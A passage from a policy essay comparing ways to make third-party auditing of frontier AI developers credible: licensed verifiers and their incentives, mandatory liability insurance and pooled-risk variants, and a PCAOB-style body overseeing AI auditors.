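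Scholl thinks verifiers would compete on speed and cost while doing the minimum the government requires. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government approval but had more to fear from refusing business than from later penalties. He also doesn't expect customers to demand strictness. Buyers of a building don't want it to burn down, but much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the buyer, so AI buyers may see light oversight as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

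Freedman's answer is to let the government revoke a verifier's licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could do so before any disaster if it found that a developer's safeguards were inadequate and the verifier hadn't reported the problem. This is a stronger threat than any the rating agencies faced. But it works only if someone checks for such failures, and the bill allows repeat assessments without requiring them.

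The government might also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence. If only two IVOs could assess the largest developers, closing one would leave the other with all the work. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. An IVO that expects the same treatment has less reason to worry about losing its licence. Fines, or a one-year ban on new clients, would be easier to impose and so more believable as threats.

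On present evidence, Scholl has the stronger argument about how verifiers are selected. Rating agencies and emissions-testing garages show the risk of letting those who want a favourable result choose among competing testers. Freedman is more convincing on the problem with rigid rules, since any list of tests written today would soon be obsolete. The two positions are compatible, because a state could license verifiers, let each develop its own methods, and still decide which one assesses each developer.

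### Insurers with money at stake

An auditor that wrongly passes a developer usually loses nothing if a disaster follows, whereas an insurer would have to pay. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, argued in AI Frontiers that the law should make developers buy liability insurance, so that those who assess the risk have their own money at stake. The insurer would examine the developer, or hire someone to do so, and then set a premium. A developer could still shop around for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that underpriced the risk would expect to lose money.

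The same institute, LawAI, uses fire insurance to show how this could reduce harm as well as spread its cost. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, but gains nothing from protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits whenever a fire doesn't spread, so it has reason to demand or pay for better protection.

The argument weakens when losses exceed the policy's limit. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and its policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. Safeguards that halved the risk would save the insurer $5 million a year and everyone else $495 million. The insurer wouldn't pay $6 million a year for them, even though they would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year.

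Insurers also struggle to assess the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they can't tell which models their customers use or whether claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Several large insurers have sought permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Those problems concern companies that use AI, and rare catastrophes at frontier developers would be even harder to price. Insurers would therefore need good audits to assess the risk before they could replace bad audits.

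Two variants are meant to deal with very large losses. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run and independent experts help to model the risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, which is easy to measure. But a fee based on computing power alone would charge careful and careless developers the same amount for runs of the same size.

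The other variant would make developers share liability for one another's disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that they might then insure themselves jointly, as many large American law firms do, and watch one another closely. The nuclear industry's experience with INPO partly supports this. Rival developers understand the technology better than any insurer. However, they would have to show each other sensitive information, and they might agree to tolerate a risk they all wanted to take.

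### An overseer of AI auditors

The least disruptive reform lets developers keep choosing and paying their auditors, but adds a body to oversee those auditors. This body would register audit firms, inspect their files without warning, repeat some of their work, and punish firms that reported inaccurately. A levy could fund it, so that neither developers nor auditors controlled its budget.

Laws and proposals already provide for parts of such a body. California will have a registry of auditors, a duty to keep evidence for ten years and the power to suspend an IVO. The FRONTIER Act would add licences and access to full reports. Neither provides for the kind of regular audit inspections that the PCAOB carries out.

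Critics can fairly say that an overseer leaves the auditor's conflict of interest in place, because the auditor still wants the developer's next contract and will be as lenient as it thinks the overseer will allow. Defenders can reply that Lamoreaux found improvements even though the companies still paid their auditors, and that no comparable study shows the effect of pooled funding on its own.

The PCAOB can inspect only a fraction of company audits, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI overseer could inspect every audit every year. If there were six developers, each with a $1 million AAL-2 audit, repeating a fifth of the work would cost about $1.2 million in total, assuming that costs rise in proportion to the work.

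Because there are so few AI specialists to recruit, the overseer might hire inspectors who go easy on former colleagues or future employers. Bans on moving directly between the overseer and the organisations it inspects would help, but would shrink the pool of candidates further. The overseer could hire some inspectors from other fields, such as nuclear safety or financial auditing, to check records and procedures, and keep its AI specialists for the technical judgements.
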